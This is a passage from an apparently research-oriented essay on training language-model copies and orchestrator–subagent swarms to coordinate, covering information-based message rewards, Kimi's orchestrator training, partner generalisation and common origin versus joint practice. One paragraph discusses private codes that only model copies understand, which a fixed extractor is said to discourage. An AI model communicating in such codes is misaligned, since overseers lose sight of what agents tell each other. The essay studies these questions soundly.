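*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual messages. Copies of one model must find the best of four options in a table of ratings, and each copy sees only part of the table. A message earns credit for making the correct option look more probable to the listeners. If it raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each gains one bit and the message earns two bits of credit. A request for a rating earns credit for the information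 that a truthful answer would provide. Copies also earn credit for using what they have heard. Training updates a single policy that all the copies share.

The trained models did better on average on all seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks, for each of three starting models. The sum of the seven scores, each out of 100, rose by 25 to 32 points, or by 2 to 11 when only the team's final result counted. The main results are for teams running on a single model, so they show transfer to new tasks but not to new partners.

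This training should also discourage private codes. A separate program, partly based on a language model with fixed weights, has to extract the ratings from each message before they can earn credit, so a message that only the copies understood would earn nothing. Hanabi's rules, by contrast, reward any signal that leads the partner to the right move.

### Training only the main agent

In Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a main agent, the orchestrator, learns when to create subagents and what to ask of them. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats their reports as part of the orchestrator's environment. The team says it trains only the orchestrator because a correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did well, and because training both the orchestrator and the subagents at once can be unstable.

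The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first part rewards creating subagents, because an orchestrator may otherwise keep doing everything itself. The second rewards subtasks that subagents complete, which stops the orchestrator from creating subagents with nothing useful to do. The third rewards the quality of the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the third part remains. On broad searches, the Kimi Team report that the swarm raised a measure of accuracy from 72.8% to 79.0% compared with a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast.

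Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* describes the same arrangement for the next version. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for the later K3 Swarm model, names the same training method and gives a limit of 300 subagents. *E³-Orch* (2026) also updates only the orchestrator. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found only one industrial system in its collection, K2.5, whose developer had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Public reports may therefore be an incomplete record of how often companies train their models in teams.

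Freezing one copy during training changes which conventions can arise. Suppose that in the two-lever game, a language model already picks lever A 70% of the time because of the lever's name. If both copies learn, they end up always pulling A. If one is frozen, the other still learns to always pull A, but they match only 70% of the time because the frozen copy doesn't change. Similarly, an orchestrator trained with frozen subagents can learn what they already understand, but it can't teach them a new code through training.

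Separate self-play runs may reach compatible conventions more often when they start from one language model than when they start from random weights, as Hanabi networks do. Random weights give each run different initial preferences. In the same example, all runs from the language model start with the same 70% preference and would usually strengthen it. This prediction comes from a very simple game, and it fails where the model has no clear initial preference.

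Wu and colleagues point out a possible mismatch when a developer trains only the orchestrator and then uses its updated weights for the subagents too. The orchestrator and subagents would have identical weights, but the orchestrator would be working with subagents it had not trained with. Moonshot's training makes the orchestrator somewhat less dependent on one particular partner, since it works first with small subagents and later with larger ones.

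### Tests with unfamiliar partners

In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) argue that agents often fail with new partners because they have learned to rely on another agent's effort. In their version of Overcooked, both agents earn 10 points when an onion goes into the pot, but each loses points for its own movements. In all 30 runs of a standard training method, one agent learned to avoid moving while the other did the work. If two agents that have learned to avoid moving are paired, they achieve little together.

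Qu and colleagues address this problem by training each agent with an adversary in place of its partner. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalized for departing from the real partner's behavior. An agent that leaves all the work to its partner does badly with this adversary, so it learns to contribute.

They also applied the method to language models that debate school mathematics problems in pairs. They paired four Qwen models of different sizes and counted a problem as solved only if both models ended with the right answer. The method improved all six pairings, in one case from 71.0% to 84.8% and in the others by about 2 to 4 points. Each Qwen model also did 2 to 8 points better with a Llama partner that had received none of this training. These results show that success with an unfamiliar partner depends partly on how a model was trained, but they compare two ways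 of training and don't measure how much a model loses when it changes partners.

Practice can also improve a shared text without changing any weights. Hayler and colleagues used an automated search to rewrite their coordination principle, scoring each version by how well programs written in separate sessions of Grok 4.1 Fast played two games together. The best version modestly improved coordination between programs written by different models. But when they tested it on models other than Grok 4.1 Fast, it didn't improve coordination between separate programs written by the same model.

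### Two readings of common origin

Meulemans and colleagues describe two ways agents can become similar. They may share a creation process, as when several AIs run on one base model or organisms have genes in common, or they may separately arrive at similar solutions to the same task. In either case, an agent can use what it knows about its own behaviour to predict another's.

The evidence supports the view that copies of one model can coordinate without practice or messages because their common origin gives them similar habits. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiments, copies gave the same answer more often than different models did. The copies studied by Tan and colleagues found one another's notes under page titles that nobody had arranged in advance. Self-play agents from separate training runs have no comparable shared habits to rely on.

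The opposing view is that correlated behaviour without joint practice is narrow and brittle. Copies match where the model has a strong habit and each copy sees the situation in the same way. They may fail when one copy has to interpret what another means, because they have not practised the two roles together. Examples include Qwen3-Max-Thinking's incompatible habits as Alice and Bob, and the clashing programs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in separate sessions. Shared habits can even do harm when copies need to choose differently.

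Both views have support, partly because they draw on different tasks. Common origin helps most when copies must give the same answer, and joint practice helps most when a sender and a receiver must share a code. But agents that practice together can coordinate poorly with unfamiliar partners, as Hanabi agents do.

Existing comparisons also tend to mix the two causes. Copies that have trained together share both their origin and their practice, and different models that have never met share neither. An experiment with two language models, X and Y, could separate them by training each model under two conditions on the same signalling task, with each model taking both roles:

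| Training | Test with two copies of X | Test with X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each model trains only with its own copies | Common origin and joint practice | Neither |
| X and Y train only with each other | Common origin without joint practice | Joint practice without common origin |

If common origin is enough to make copies good partners, two copies of X should do well together under both kinds of training. If joint practice matters more, X should do well with whichever partner it trained with. When X trains with Y, for example, it might learn to send messages in one code and read Y's messages in another. Two copies of X would then misunderstand each other despite having identical weights.

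The test should also vary the copies' inputs, such as by giving one copy instructions in another language or a different set of tools. If two copies of X still match much more often than X and Y do, their common origin is useful under the conditions companies deploy them in. If the advantage disappears, it depended on the copies reading nearly the same text. Yuan and colleagues' copies showed this kind of dependence. Without further guidance, they failed to share targets because one of them saw the list in reverse.
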